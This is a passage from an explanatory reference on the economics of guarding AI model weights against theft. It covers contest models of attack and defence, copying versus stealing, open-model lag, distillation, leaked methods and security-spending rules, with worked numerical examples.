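A defender may also tolerate theft because the money needed to deter it has a better use. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández-Lagos and Mazzuca, 2021) models an early farming settlement that faces raiders. The settlement can spend its income on consumption, on defence, or on investments such as irrigation that raise its income in the next period. The raiders see these choices and decide how hard to attack. If they win, they take the land and its future income.

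The paradox in the paper's title is that investment makes the settlement richer but also gives the raiders more to fight for, and the danger of a raid discourages people from investing.

The outcome depends on the return on investment and on "defence capability", Dal Bó and colleagues' term for how much defence a unit of spending buys. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015), an earlier version, solves the model explicitly and finds all four combinations of security and prosperity.

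For instance, suppose the settlement has an income of 100, each unit of spending buys 2 units of defence, and each unit of investment returns 4. To deter the raiders completely, the settlement has to spend about 83 on defence. That leaves 17 to invest, for a safe income of 167 in the next period. If it instead spends 62.5 on defence and invests 37.5, its next income is 250. It has a 71 percent chance of keeping that income, so it does better on average, with 177.

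The settlement in this model tolerates raiders because the gains from growth justify the risk. The raiders have no budget limit, so poverty on their part can't be the reason. Dal Bó and colleagues see this in the Saxons who faced the Vikings and the Chinese who faced the Mongols, who kept growing without full security.

Weak defences can also stop growth. If a unit of spending buys only 1 unit of defence, the settlement invests nothing, even when each unit invested would return 3. VoxEU's *Failed states and the paradox of civilisation* gives an example from South Carolina on the eve of American independence, where an Anglican minister reported that rich men left the finest land uncleared for fear of bandits.

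A higher starting income pays for more defence but also attracts a stronger attack, so it doesn't get a settlement out of this trap. Dal Bó and colleagues find that when defence capability is too low, no starting income is high enough to produce secure growth. Cheaper or better defence does help. Egypt was protected by the deserts around it. The cities of Sumer had no such protection, but they were rich enough to build walls that made their later defence more effective.

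AI developers resemble the settlement because they invest much of their income in better models, which are more attractive targets. A developer with fast-growing revenue can't assume it will become safer just because it can afford a larger security budget. It may gain more from security techniques that make each dollar spent on protection more effective, as the walls did for Sumer.

### Criminals and states as thieves of AI models

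The limited-budget example suggests treating criminal groups with small budgets differently from rich states. Such a group can do only limited damage, so a developer may reasonably stop most of its attempts without trying to stop them all. The stolen credentials that Greig described are an example. The charges are painful, but the victim can cancel the credentials and carry on.

A defender facing a rich state has no comparably good middle option. If θ is 1, the defender should spend the full 50 on deterrence. If it has fortified by only 23, to guard against small criminals, the state spends 19 and takes 45 percent of the defender's output. If θ is 4, the defender keeps only 25 at best, as before.

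A defender sometimes has to consider small predators together, because their budgets add up. Three gangs with budgets of 5 each have 15 between them, which is above the switching point, so the defender should deter all three even though it would tolerate any one of them alone. This is the limited-budget counterpart of Grossman and Kim's condition on the number of predators.

A rich state may also have only a small budget for a particular theft. If it gives a developer's model low priority, it may behave like a poor predator for years, until the model becomes important to it. The best level of fortification jumps at the switching point, so a developer that waits for evidence of the change would have to double its protection quickly.

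### A theft that the owner cannot undo

The most serious objection to tolerating theft of model weights is that a single theft makes the developer lose control of the whole file for good, because nobody can ensure that the thief deletes every copy. By contrast, a farmer who loses 30 percent of a crop still has the rest and can build a better fence next year.

With S = 10, toleration was better than deterrence by 53.7 to 50. If the defender loses the model's whole value in a theft, the 53.7 is the average of a 70 percent chance of 77 and a 30 percent chance of nothing. A company with one leading model can't spread that risk over many models, and if it is even moderately risk-averse it will take the certain 50. The case for toleration is stronger against a predator with a budget of 1, where tolerating theft gives the defender a 90 percent chance of 91.

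Repeated attempts make toleration worse for the defender, who has to stop every one. In the table, toleration left the defender with 64 against a predator that had 5. Suppose this predator can make three separate attempts with 5 each, early enough that any success costs the defender the model's whole value. A defender that tolerates these attempts does best by fortifying by 30, which leaves it with 44 on average, so it should now choose deterrence. The relevant budget is what the thief can spend over the model's useful life, which may be far more than the cost of one intrusion.

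Because the theft of a model's weights is permanent, a developer also can't follow the dynasties' strategy of tolerating theft now and deterring it later, at least for any single model. A developer that strengthens its security after a theft protects only its next model. That still has some value, because new models replace old ones quickly, but it doesn't help if the stolen model was already dangerous in the wrong hands.

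For finished frontier weights, the objection removes most of the case for deliberately accepting theft when deterrence is affordable. It applies much less to a developer's other assets, such as account credentials or replaceable equipment, where losses are partial and the owner can recover from them. Where attack is too effective, deterrence is still unaffordable, and the developer will face some risk of theft whatever it does. The permanence of the loss is then a reason to look for ways to make attack less effective or a stolen file less useful.

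## What changes when the thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original?

When raiders steal a farmer's grain, they gain what the farmer loses, minus whatever the fighting destroys. A thief who copies model weights leaves the developer with the original file. The developer can still run the model and sell access to it, so its loss may be much smaller than the thief's gain. The loss may be much larger if the thief uses the model to cause harm.

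Two numbers measure the defender's loss and the predator's gain separately. The defender's loss share, λ (lambda), is the fraction of the weights' value that the defender loses when someone else obtains a copy. The predator's gain share, γ (gamma), is the value of the stolen copy to the predator, as a fraction of the weights' value to the defender. If a model is worth $100 billion to its developer, a λ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.2 mean that a theft costs the developer $50 billion and gains the thief $20 billion. When raiders steal grain without destroying any of it, both numbers are 1.

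### What the owner loses and what the thief gains

How much revenue the developer loses depends on what the thief does with the copy. A rival company that sells cheap access to the stolen model takes customers from the developer. An intelligence agency that uses the model in secret takes none, so the developer's commercial loss may be close to zero even if the agency gains a great deal. If the thief publishes the file, anyone can use it to undercut the developer, and the copy gives the thief no advantage over others who download it.

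A country can also lose its lead through a theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have time to make very powerful AI safe if it led China by one or two years, but not by one or two months. He also worried that terrorists and rogue states could run a stolen model without its safeguards. The essay is advocacy and doesn't measure these losses. But they would fall largely on people outside the company, so a government may set λ much higher than the developer does.

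The thief's gain depends first on whether it has the chips to run the model. Many Chinese developers are short of them. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A chip shortage affects γ in two opposite ways. A thief with few chips can't serve a stolen model to millions of customers, which lowers γ. But the theft also gives it a model that it lacked the chips to train, which raises γ. The first effect probably matters more to a company that wants to sell access, and the second to a military that needs a modest number of copies for its own work. Epoch AI mentions smuggled chips and rented cloud computers as ways for Chinese developers to get more computing power, and both would weaken the first effect.

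The value of a copy also depends on the models and know-how the thief already has. A state whose own models are nearly as good gains little from stealing a slightly better one. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without knowledge of how the model was made, but that the weights of a model able to carry out AI research on its own would let a country far behind catch up. If he is right, γ could rise steeply from one generation of models to the next.

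### Grossman's model of stolen ideas

The nearest published model, Grossman's *Inventors and Pirates* (2005), is about ideas. In it, potentially creative people each choose whether to invent things or live off other people's inventions. Inventors divide their effort between creating ideas and guarding them. Guarding includes locks, patents, lawyers and encryption, and even working on a less valuable idea because it is harder to copy.

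An inventor keeps a share G / (G + θR) of an idea's value, where G is the effort spent on guarding relative to creating, and R is the number of pirates per inventor. This is the familiar contest function, with pirates in place of attack spending. Grossman mentions, for example, that compression technology raised θ by making music easier to pirate, and that better encryption would lower it.

If everyone is equally talented, R and G both settle at θ. If θ is one half, a third of the people become pirates and inventors spend a third of their effort on guarding. Inventors keep two thirds of the value of their ideas, and the total value created is 44 percent of what it would be if everyone invented and nobody had to guard.

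The results change when a few people are far more talented than the rest. The geniuses then invent and everyone else pirates. Suppose that θ is one half and there is one genius for every 50 ordinary people. Under Grossman's formulas, the geniuses spend five sixths of their effort on guarding and keep only a sixth of the value of what they create. If they all cut their guarding to just over a third of their effort, they would still prefer inventing to pirating, and the total value of their ideas would be about four times as high. But each genius would be poorer, because pirates would take nearly all of that value.

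Grossman concludes that inventors probably guard too much, because less guarding would raise the total value of ideas created. An inventor counts everything a pirate takes as a loss, but for the population as a whole it has only changed hands. Another effect pushes inventors toward guarding too little, since no single inventor takes into account that heavy guarding by everyone would turn pirates into inventors. When talent is very unequal, this benefit is too small to justify the extra guarding, because the former pirates would invent little of value.

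Grossman's model captures copying only in part. He assumes that an idea's total saleable value stays the same however many people sell it, so pirates gain exactly what the inventor loses and λ equals γ. This assumption fits pirated books, where both sides sell to the same readers, but not a state that runs a stolen AI model for its own purposes and takes no customers from the developer. He adds in a note that piracy can benefit society by lowering prices and letting more people use an idea. Cheap access to a capable AI model could have the same benefit, but unlike a book, the model could also help its user break into a power station.

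Each inventor in Grossman's model also takes the number of pirates as given, so none can deter piracy alone. But when a developer faces only one or two foreign intelligence agencies, its own security can change their decision whether to steal the weights.

### A spending rule for things that can be copied

The rule in this part adapts Grossman and Kim's approach for this reference and is not a published result. It keeps the earlier models' contest function and order of moves but lets λ and γ differ.

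The weights are worth V to the defender, who spends h on security. The predator sees h and then chooses an attack of size z, which costs 1 per unit. (Attackers who can't see the defences are a separate problem.) The theft succeeds with probability θz / (h + θz). If it succeeds, the predator gains γV and the defender loses λV.

The predator's expected profit is therefore

γV × θz / (h + θz) − z

Attack effectiveness and the predator's gain matter only through their product, so it helps to write k = θγ. The profit is then

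z × [kV / (h + θz) − 1]

By the same reasoning as in the one-sided model above, no attack can be profitable once h reaches kV, so the deterrence level is kV.

Below that level, the predator expands its attack until (h + θz)² = kVh. The chance p that the weights stay safe is h / (h + θz), which becomes √[h / (kV)]. Turned round, this gives the price of any level of safety:

h = p²kV

Full safety costs kV, while an even chance of keeping the weights costs a quarter of that. Early improvements in safety are cheap and later ones are expensive. The defender chooses p to make the sum of its security spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

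p²kV + (1 − p)λV

Raising p slightly costs 2pkV and saves λV per unit of p. The two are equal at p = λ / (2k). Since p is a probability and can't exceed 1, there are two cases, depending on whether λ / (2k) is greater than 1.

- If λ is at least 2k, the defender buys full safety. It spends kV and the predator doesn't attack.
- If λ is less than 2k, the defender spends λ²V / (4k), and theft succeeds with probability 1 − λ / (2k).

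When λ equals γ, the condition for deterrence is that θ is at most one half, the same as in the two-country version of "Swords or Plowshares" when fighting destroys nothing. The ratio γ/λ takes the place of the destruction term in that model but, unlike that term, can exceed 1. A secret theft that harms the owner little and helps the thief a lot is therefore hard to deter.

The two shares affect spending differently. In the deterrence case, a higher λ does not change spending, because the defender is already paying for full safety and needs only to match the predator's prospects. In the toleration case, spending rises with the square of λ, so a defender that stands to lose twice as much spends four times as much, up to the deterrence level.

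### An example with weights worth $100 billion

If V is $100 billion and λ is 0.5, a theft would cost the defender $50 billion. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The table shows how the answer changes with k, in billions of dollars.

| k | Security spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss from theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
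| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 75% | 37.5 | 43.75 |

As k increases, spending rises at first because deterrence costs more but is still worth paying for. Spending peaks at k = 0.25, where the defender spends $25 billion, half of what it would lose in a theft. Under this rule, spending never exceeds half of the possible loss, whatever the values of θ and γ.

Beyond the peak, the defender buys less safety as safety gets more expensive. Between k = 0.5 and k = 1, the price of any given chance of keeping the weights doubles, and the defender halves that chance, from 50 to 25 percent. The cost of safety is proportional to the square of the chance, so halving the chance would cut spending to a quarter at the old price. Because the price has doubled, spending falls only to half. Full deterrence would cost $50 billion at k = 0.5, as much as the loss it prevents, and $100 billion at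 k = 1.

In the earlier one-sided model, spending stayed at half of the defender's resources once attack became very effective, because the predator would have taken part of any output the defender didn't spend on fortification. Here the weights already exist, their value is fixed, and the defender would certainly have kept any money it didn't spend on security.

As in the earlier example, the budget alone is a poor measure of safety, because it falls in the last two rows of the table while the total cost keeps rising.

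A developer also needs to know which side of the peak it is on before it reacts to news about attackers. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Stealing weights from a guarded company takes much more than one browser flaw, and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. But if such tools favour attackers overall, k rises. A rise from 0.1 to 0.25 would call for two and a half times as much spending, while a rise from 0.25 to 0.5 would call for half as much.

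Past the peak, the defender gains most from lowering k. The total cost is $43.75 billion at k = 1 and $25 billion at k = 0.25, so the defender should be willing to pay up to $18.75 billion to lower k from 1 to 0.25. It would then also raise its ordinary security budget from $6.25 billion to $25 billion, because safety would now be worth buying.

Such a change can work through γ as well as θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a state with plenty of chips values a copy as highly as the owner values the weights, so γ is 1 and k is 0.5. If a lack of chips cuts γ to 0.2, k falls to 0.1. The defender's spending then falls only from $12.5 billion to $10 billion, but the chance of theft drops from one half to zero.

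### How long the protection has to last

Model weights lose value quickly as newer models appear, whereas grain can keep for years. Every spending figure in the rule is a multiple of V, so if the weights lose half their value and λ and k stay the same, the defender should spend half as much guarding them.

This means a security measure that slows a thief down can discourage theft even if it would eventually fail. Suppose a copy is useful for six months, until an equally good model is free to download, and its value is spread evenly over that time. A thief who needs three months to get in obtains only half the value. At k = 0.1, the deterrence level for $100 billion of weights falls from $10 billion to $5 billion.

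The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a stolen copy stays useful. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, the copy is worth little to the thief, and the owner has little left to lose from the theft. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, up from three months in its study of the previous October. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

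That test favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also said the true gap may be larger, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more to public tests, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

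Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a skill that bears directly on misuse. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the open model GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer operations. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

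All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The length of protection depends on the second measure, which is a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower improves at the same speed as the leader did.

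Epoch AI's data allow a rough forward-looking estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the index. The best open model gained about 3.4 points between late January and late April 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot replaced Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K2.6. At that pace, open models would need about six and a half months to gain 8 points. But progress comes in jumps, and two models with wide margins of error are a weak basis for a forecast. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, though that doesn't prove it matched them at hacking.

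Six months is a reasonable minimum for protecting a new model's weights, and a year is safer. That period should start when training finishes, since a thief can take a model that the developer is still testing. It would need to be longer if developers such as Moonshot stopped publishing their weights.

A developer that releases a new model every few months always has a new one to protect, so its overall need for security doesn't fall just because each model has a short useful life. It can relax its protection of old weights, but it has to keep the buildings, staff checks and secure servers in place for the next model.

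A stolen model that speeds up AI research could also help the thief build its successor, a benefit that would last after the stolen model was out of date. Epoch AI described the help that companies got from their own models in the spring of 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to matter more within a few years. The more this help matters, the less useful the four-month lag is for judging how long a developer needs to protect its weights.

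### Copying a model through its public interface

Guarding the model weights does not stop distillation, because a rival can train on answers collected through the interface customers use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious for a busy customer.

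Analysts disagree about how much distillation achieves. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that it might let a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation played at most a small part in Moonshot's strongest model, and credits the company's own work on data, algorithms and scale. Distillation needs relatively little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

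Distillation also loses some of the original model's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent respectively. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks and less well elsewhere. A company that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task still has to do large-scale training by trial and error.

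Distillation reduces what is at stake in protecting the file. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it gives a rival 40 percent of what the weights would have given, and costs the developer 40 percent of what a theft would have cost. Only the remaining 60 percent of γ and λ then depends on guarding the file. With the other numbers as before and an original k of 0.25, the right amount to spend on protecting the weights falls from $25 billion to $15 billion. The developer also loses $20 billion to distillation however well it protects the file.

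Once the developer spends enough on protecting the file to deter theft, spending more on it achieves nothing, and the money may do more good in detecting fraudulent accounts. The developer can also keep its strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. This makes distillation harder but gives up revenue, which is a cost of guarding in Grossman's broad sense.

### Leaked research methods

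Stealing research methods is another way to get around the protection of the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind them, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that learned a rival's methods early could therefore save much of its computing costs.

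Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher can give away an important idea in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge, and their experts thought getting it through people was highly feasible even for weak attackers. As the main remedy, they describe dividing the knowledge so that few employees know all of it. At the higher levels of protection, this would restrict daily work more than guarding a central file does.

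A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model at once. A thief who steals a method needs chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can then use it on many later models. Some methods stay valuable for years, while some give an advantage for only a few weeks because other people soon discover them independently.

Even perfect secrecy inside a company wouldn't keep every method from its rivals, because once they know that something is possible, they work to reproduce it. Epoch AI points out that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. But stealing the weights would still save time, because a company that learned a method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in the meantime.

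A leak of methods can raise or lower the value of the weights to a thief. A thief that can use the methods to train a similar model has less reason to steal the file, so γ falls. But a thief without enough chips to do that may gain more from the file once it knows how to improve it, so γ rises. Aschenbrenner's remark about GPT-4 without its recipe describes the reverse case, in which a thief has the weights but not the methods. He argued that methods needed strong protection years before weights did, because companies were already working out the techniques that later models would depend on.

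Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat securing the weights as the basis for protecting those techniques.

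## Which of the model's assumptions change the answer most?

If the weights are worth $100 billion, the loss share λ is one half, and k (attack effectiveness multiplied by the predator's gain share) is 0.1, then under the spending rule adapted above, the defender spends $10 billion and nobody attacks. That answer depends on four assumptions: the predator can see the defences, there is only one way in, the predator adjusts its effort to what it sees, and attack effectiveness stays the same however much both sides invest.

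The number of routes an attacker can take to the weights changes the answer most. With five equally exposed routes instead of one, the defender's best option is to spend about $17 billion, and it still loses the weights 60 percent of the time. Hiding the defences matters less, and mainly to a defender that could otherwise have deterred the attack. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real model.

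### When the predator cannot see the defences

Suppose the predator has to choose its attack without seeing how much the defender has spent. Each side then takes the other's spending as given and adds to its own until one more dollar brings in exactly a dollar. For the defender, that means

λV × θz / (h + θz)² = 1

and for the predator,

γV × θh / (h + θz)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives z/h = γ/λ, so the two budgets are in the same ratio as the two sides' stakes. Putting this back into the equations gives

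chance of theft = k / (λ + k)

security spending = kλ²V / (λ + k)²

In the example, the defender spends about $6.9 billion and theft succeeds about 17 percent of the time. The expected loss is $8.3 billion, so the total cost is $15.3 billion instead of $10 billion.

Spending the full $10 billion in secret wouldn't restore deterrence. The predator can't respond to money it doesn't see, so its attack would stay the same. The extra $3.1 billion would cut the chance of theft only to 12 percent, saving about $2.2 billion.

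As in the earlier example with a fixed prize, an outcome with no attack can't be an equilibrium, because the defender would then cut its protection and make attacking worthwhile. In *The Attack-and-Defense Conflict with the Gun-and-Butter Dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2024) check this for a game where both sides also produce. Each side can spend none, some or all of its resources on the conflict, which makes nine combinations. The three without an attack fail for the reason above. Only two of the nine can be equilibria: either both sides spend some of their resources on the conflict, or a poor attacker spends all of its resources and the defender spends some.

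Their game with equal costs matches the one-sided model above with θ = 1, in which a defender with 100 units spent 50 on visible fortification and kept 50. When both sides choose at once, the defender spends about 28 and the attacker 17, and the defender keeps about 45 on average. (The paper's printed formula puts the attacker's spending at 31, but that figure doesn't satisfy the paper's own condition for the attacker's best choice.)

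The next table compares visible and hidden defences for weights worth $100 billion with λ at 0.5. Money is in billions of dollars.

| k | Spending, visible | Chance of theft, visible | Total cost, visible | Spending, hidden | Chance of theft, hidden | Total cost, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.9 | 17% | 15.3 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 11.1 | 33% | 27.8 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 |
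| 1 | 6.25 | 75% | 43.8 | 11.1 | 67% | 44.4 |

Visibility saves the defender over $5 billion when k is 0.1 and nothing when k is 0.5. At k = 1 it saves a little, for a different reason. A visibly modest defence draws a smaller attack, so the defender can spend less without losing as much as it otherwise would. A developer that can't afford deterrence therefore gains little by proving how good its security is.

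### Whether audits could make security visible

Deterrence only requires the predator to know how strong the defences are. A trusted auditor could certify that without publishing the system's layout, which security staff have good reason to keep secret because a thief who knows it can plan around it.

Some details would probably leak anyway and make attacks more effective. In the example, visible defences remain cheaper unless disclosure makes attacks more than about 50 percent more effective, which would raise k above about 0.153. At that threshold, deterrence costs $15.3 billion, the same as the total cost of hidden defences.

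The harder problem is getting the predator to believe the certificate. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the certified $10 billion of protection is real and a 10 percent chance that it is no better than $2 billion. The first dollar of attack returns $1 against the real protection and $5 against the weaker kind, so the expected return is $1.40 and the predator attacks. To deter it, the defender would have to raise the real protection to $18 billion, which is more than the total cost of hiding the defences. If the predator's doubt rises to 20 percent, no amount of real protection will deter it.

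The predator also has to expect the protection to last. A company may be tempted to cut its security spending after it passes an inspection. Spending on buildings and special hardware is more convincing than spending on staff time because the company can't easily get the money back. Frequent inspections would help with protection that is easier to cut, such as staff time.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a check that could support such inspections. The defender keeps a growing list of known attacks and a list of harmless requests. Each time a filter is updated, it must block everything on the first list and allow everything on the second, so that a new repair can't undo an old one unnoticed. Majumdar and Chavan built a small version with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their version covers only filters on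 what users type into an AI system, which are a small part of protecting weights, and passing the check doesn't show that a filter would block attacks missing from the list. A certificate for a whole company would also need human judgement about staff, buildings and suppliers.

Visible security can also move an attack elsewhere. Chowdhury and Topolyan summarise work by Bose and Konrad on several attackers and several defenders, in which the defenders compete not to be the weak target only if defences are visible. One AI developer's certificate might therefore send a foreign state to a rival developer in the same country, which is better for the company than for its government.

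### When there are many ways in

The contest function compares one attack budget with one defence budget. But a company that holds model weights has to protect many routes to them, including its staff, suppliers and network, and a thief needs only one of these to work. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hal Varian used the idea to study computer systems that are only as reliable as their least careful contributor. Kjell Hausken analysed attack and defence both for systems that need every component to hold and for systems that need only one.

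Suppose there are n equally exposed routes to the weights, and money spent on one doesn't protect the others. The predator can divide its attack among them as it likes. To deter it, the defender must make even a first small attack unprofitable on every route, so each route needs the full deterrence level kV, for a total of nkV.

If the defender spends a smaller amount h on each route, the predator spreads its effort evenly, because each route gives diminishing returns. The chance that the weights stay safe is then

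p = (h / kV)^(n/(n + 1))

With one route, this is the square root from the original rule. A defender who chooses h to minimise total cost should pay for deterrence only if λ is at least (n + 1)k. If λ is 0.5 and k is 0.1, this condition holds only with four routes or fewer.

| Routes | Total security spending ($bn) | Chance of theft | Total cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
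| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 17 | 60% | 47 |
| 10 | 0.02 | over 99% | 50 |

When a fifth route is added, the defender's best spending falls by more than half, and the weights become more likely than not to be stolen. With ten routes, the defender does best by spending almost nothing. The table shows how quickly the case for deterrence weakens if every route needs its own protection, though the last row is not advice to developers.

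How the defender divides the budget matters as well as its size. With two routes, spending $10 billion on each deters the predator completely. If the defender instead spends $15 billion on one and $5 billion on the other, the predator attacks only the weaker one and succeeds 29 percent of the time. More than half of the $15 billion is wasted, because about $7 billion would have been enough to make the predator prefer the other route.

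A developer in this position gains a lot from closing routes. Going from five routes to four lowers its total cost from $47 billion to $40 billion, and going from four to three saves another $10 billion. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, or letting fewer people reach them, can remove a route without a contest over it. Measures that work on every route are also worth more than the table suggests. For example, if a stolen file won't run on the thief's chips, every route becomes less profitable.

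Barriers protect more when a thief has to pass them one after another than when they guard separate routes. If two independent barriers each fail 30 percent of the time, a thief who must beat both succeeds 9 percent of the time. If they guard separate routes, a thief who can try both succeeds 51 percent of the time. So the number of security measures a company has is less informative than how they are arranged.

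### When the attacker does not respond

The best-known model of computer security spending, published by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb in 2002, leaves out the attacker's choice. In their model, a company faces a given expected loss, and each dollar it spends on security reduces the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. For the types of breach function they examined, the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without the spending.

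A simple case shows where that figure comes from. Let E be the expected loss without protection, and suppose each dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The total cost of spending h is

h + E × e^(−bh)

where b measures how effective the spending is. The cheapest choice is h = ln(bE) / b. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(x) / x, where x stands for bE. This share is at its largest when x equals e, and its value there is 1/e. If protection is much less effective than that, the company isn't willing to buy much of it, and if protection is much more effective, the company doesn't need much. With an expected loss of $50 billion, the ceiling is about $18.4 billion.

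The ceiling depends on the shape of the breach function. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a breach function for which the best spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss, and by slightly relaxing Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, he could get close to 100 percent. Spending a large share can be best if cheap protection does nothing. Suppose a developer can remove a $50 billion expected loss only by building a $30 billion facility, and half a facility is useless. The developer should then build the facility, spending 60 percent of the expected loss.

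When the attacker responds to defences, the best level of spending can be well above Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent limit, even if returns diminish smoothly. If the attack is fixed, the contest function used here gives a limit below theirs. The defender's best spending is then √(A × λV) − A, where A is the fixed attack strength θz, and this is never more than a quarter of the possible loss λV. If the predator sees the defences and responds, the limit is the half found earlier, because each dollar both makes a given attack less likely to succeed and discourages the predator from attacking as hard.

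If the defences are hidden, the limit falls back to a quarter. The predator still chooses its attack, but it can't react to what the defender actually spends, so the defender treats the attack as fixed. The budget depends on whether the defender can influence the predator, so a clever predator it can't influence affects the budget in the same way as a natural hazard such as bad weather.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, says that a strategic attacker raises the best level of investment above that in Gordon and Loeb's model. Under the rule used here, that is true only when attack is fairly weak. At k = 0.1, a defender that anticipates the predator's response spends $10 billion, while one that takes the attack as given spends $6.9 billion. At k = 1, the first spends $6.25 billion and the second $11.1 billion, because more spending would mainly provoke more effort from the predator.

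Treating the attacker as fixed is most misleading for a defender whose protection already works. Such a defender sees no attacks, estimates its expected loss at zero, and concludes from Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent rule that it should spend nothing. But the rule applies to the loss the defender would expect without the spending.

### When attackers' tools wear down the defence

So far, attack effectiveness has been a constant. Bono studies what happens when both sides invest in AI and the attacker's AI makes the defender's AI less useful. For instance, an attacker may study a company's automated detection and adapt to avoid it. Bono calls the resulting loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

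His formula for the chance of a breach through one entry point, in slightly changed notation, is

q = q₀m / [q₀m + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)]

q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and d is the defender's investment in AI. When the attacker invests in AI, its attack power, m, rises from 1, and the effectiveness of each unit of defence, δ, falls. The fall in δ has no effect when d is zero because there is no AI defence to weaken.

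To see how the two effects combine, suppose q₀ is one half and the attacker can buy an AI system that raises m from 1 to 1.2 and cuts δ from 1 to 0.5.

| Defender's AI investment (d) | Breach chance without attacker's AI | Breach chance with attacker's AI | Gain to attacker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 13 |
| 5 | 14% | 26% | 11 |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 5 |

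If the AI system costs the attacker as much as 8 percentage points of success are worth, the attacker won't buy it against an undefended target, but will when d is 2 or 5, and won't when d is 20. So the defender's investment can provoke the attacker into investing, though much heavier investment discourages it. Bono uses the provocation effect to interpret how the AI arms race in computer security began. He adds that the fixed cost of adopting AI is now close to zero, so attackers use it whatever the defender does.

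The defender in this example still gains from investing. At d = 2 the attacker buys the system and breaches 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when there was no AI defence. The attacker's higher return is a reason to expect smaller gains for the defender than a test against today's attackers would suggest.

In the simpler rule with visible defences, the predator's effort also grows until fortification reaches a quarter of the deterrence level, then falls to zero. Bono adds that the defender's protection loses value as the attacker invests. If it loses value slowly, the attacker gives up on AI once the defence is moderately strong, but if it loses value quickly, both sides end up spending heavily and permanently.

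He proves that there is at most one equilibrium with both sides investing, provided the attacker's power grows with diminishing returns and δ doesn't fall too fast. Under a few further conditions, both sides reach the same steady state wherever they start. So a defender that invests late reaches the same state as one that invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way. For a developer guarding model weights, one of those breaches can be the whole loss.

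Complete deterrence is also impossible in the model. An attacker that buys no AI can still attack by older methods, and the chance of a breach never reaches zero. That may be realistic for a company that many people attack constantly, but it means the results show how much AI each side buys, not whether a state decides to attempt a theft.

### Sharing warnings between entry points

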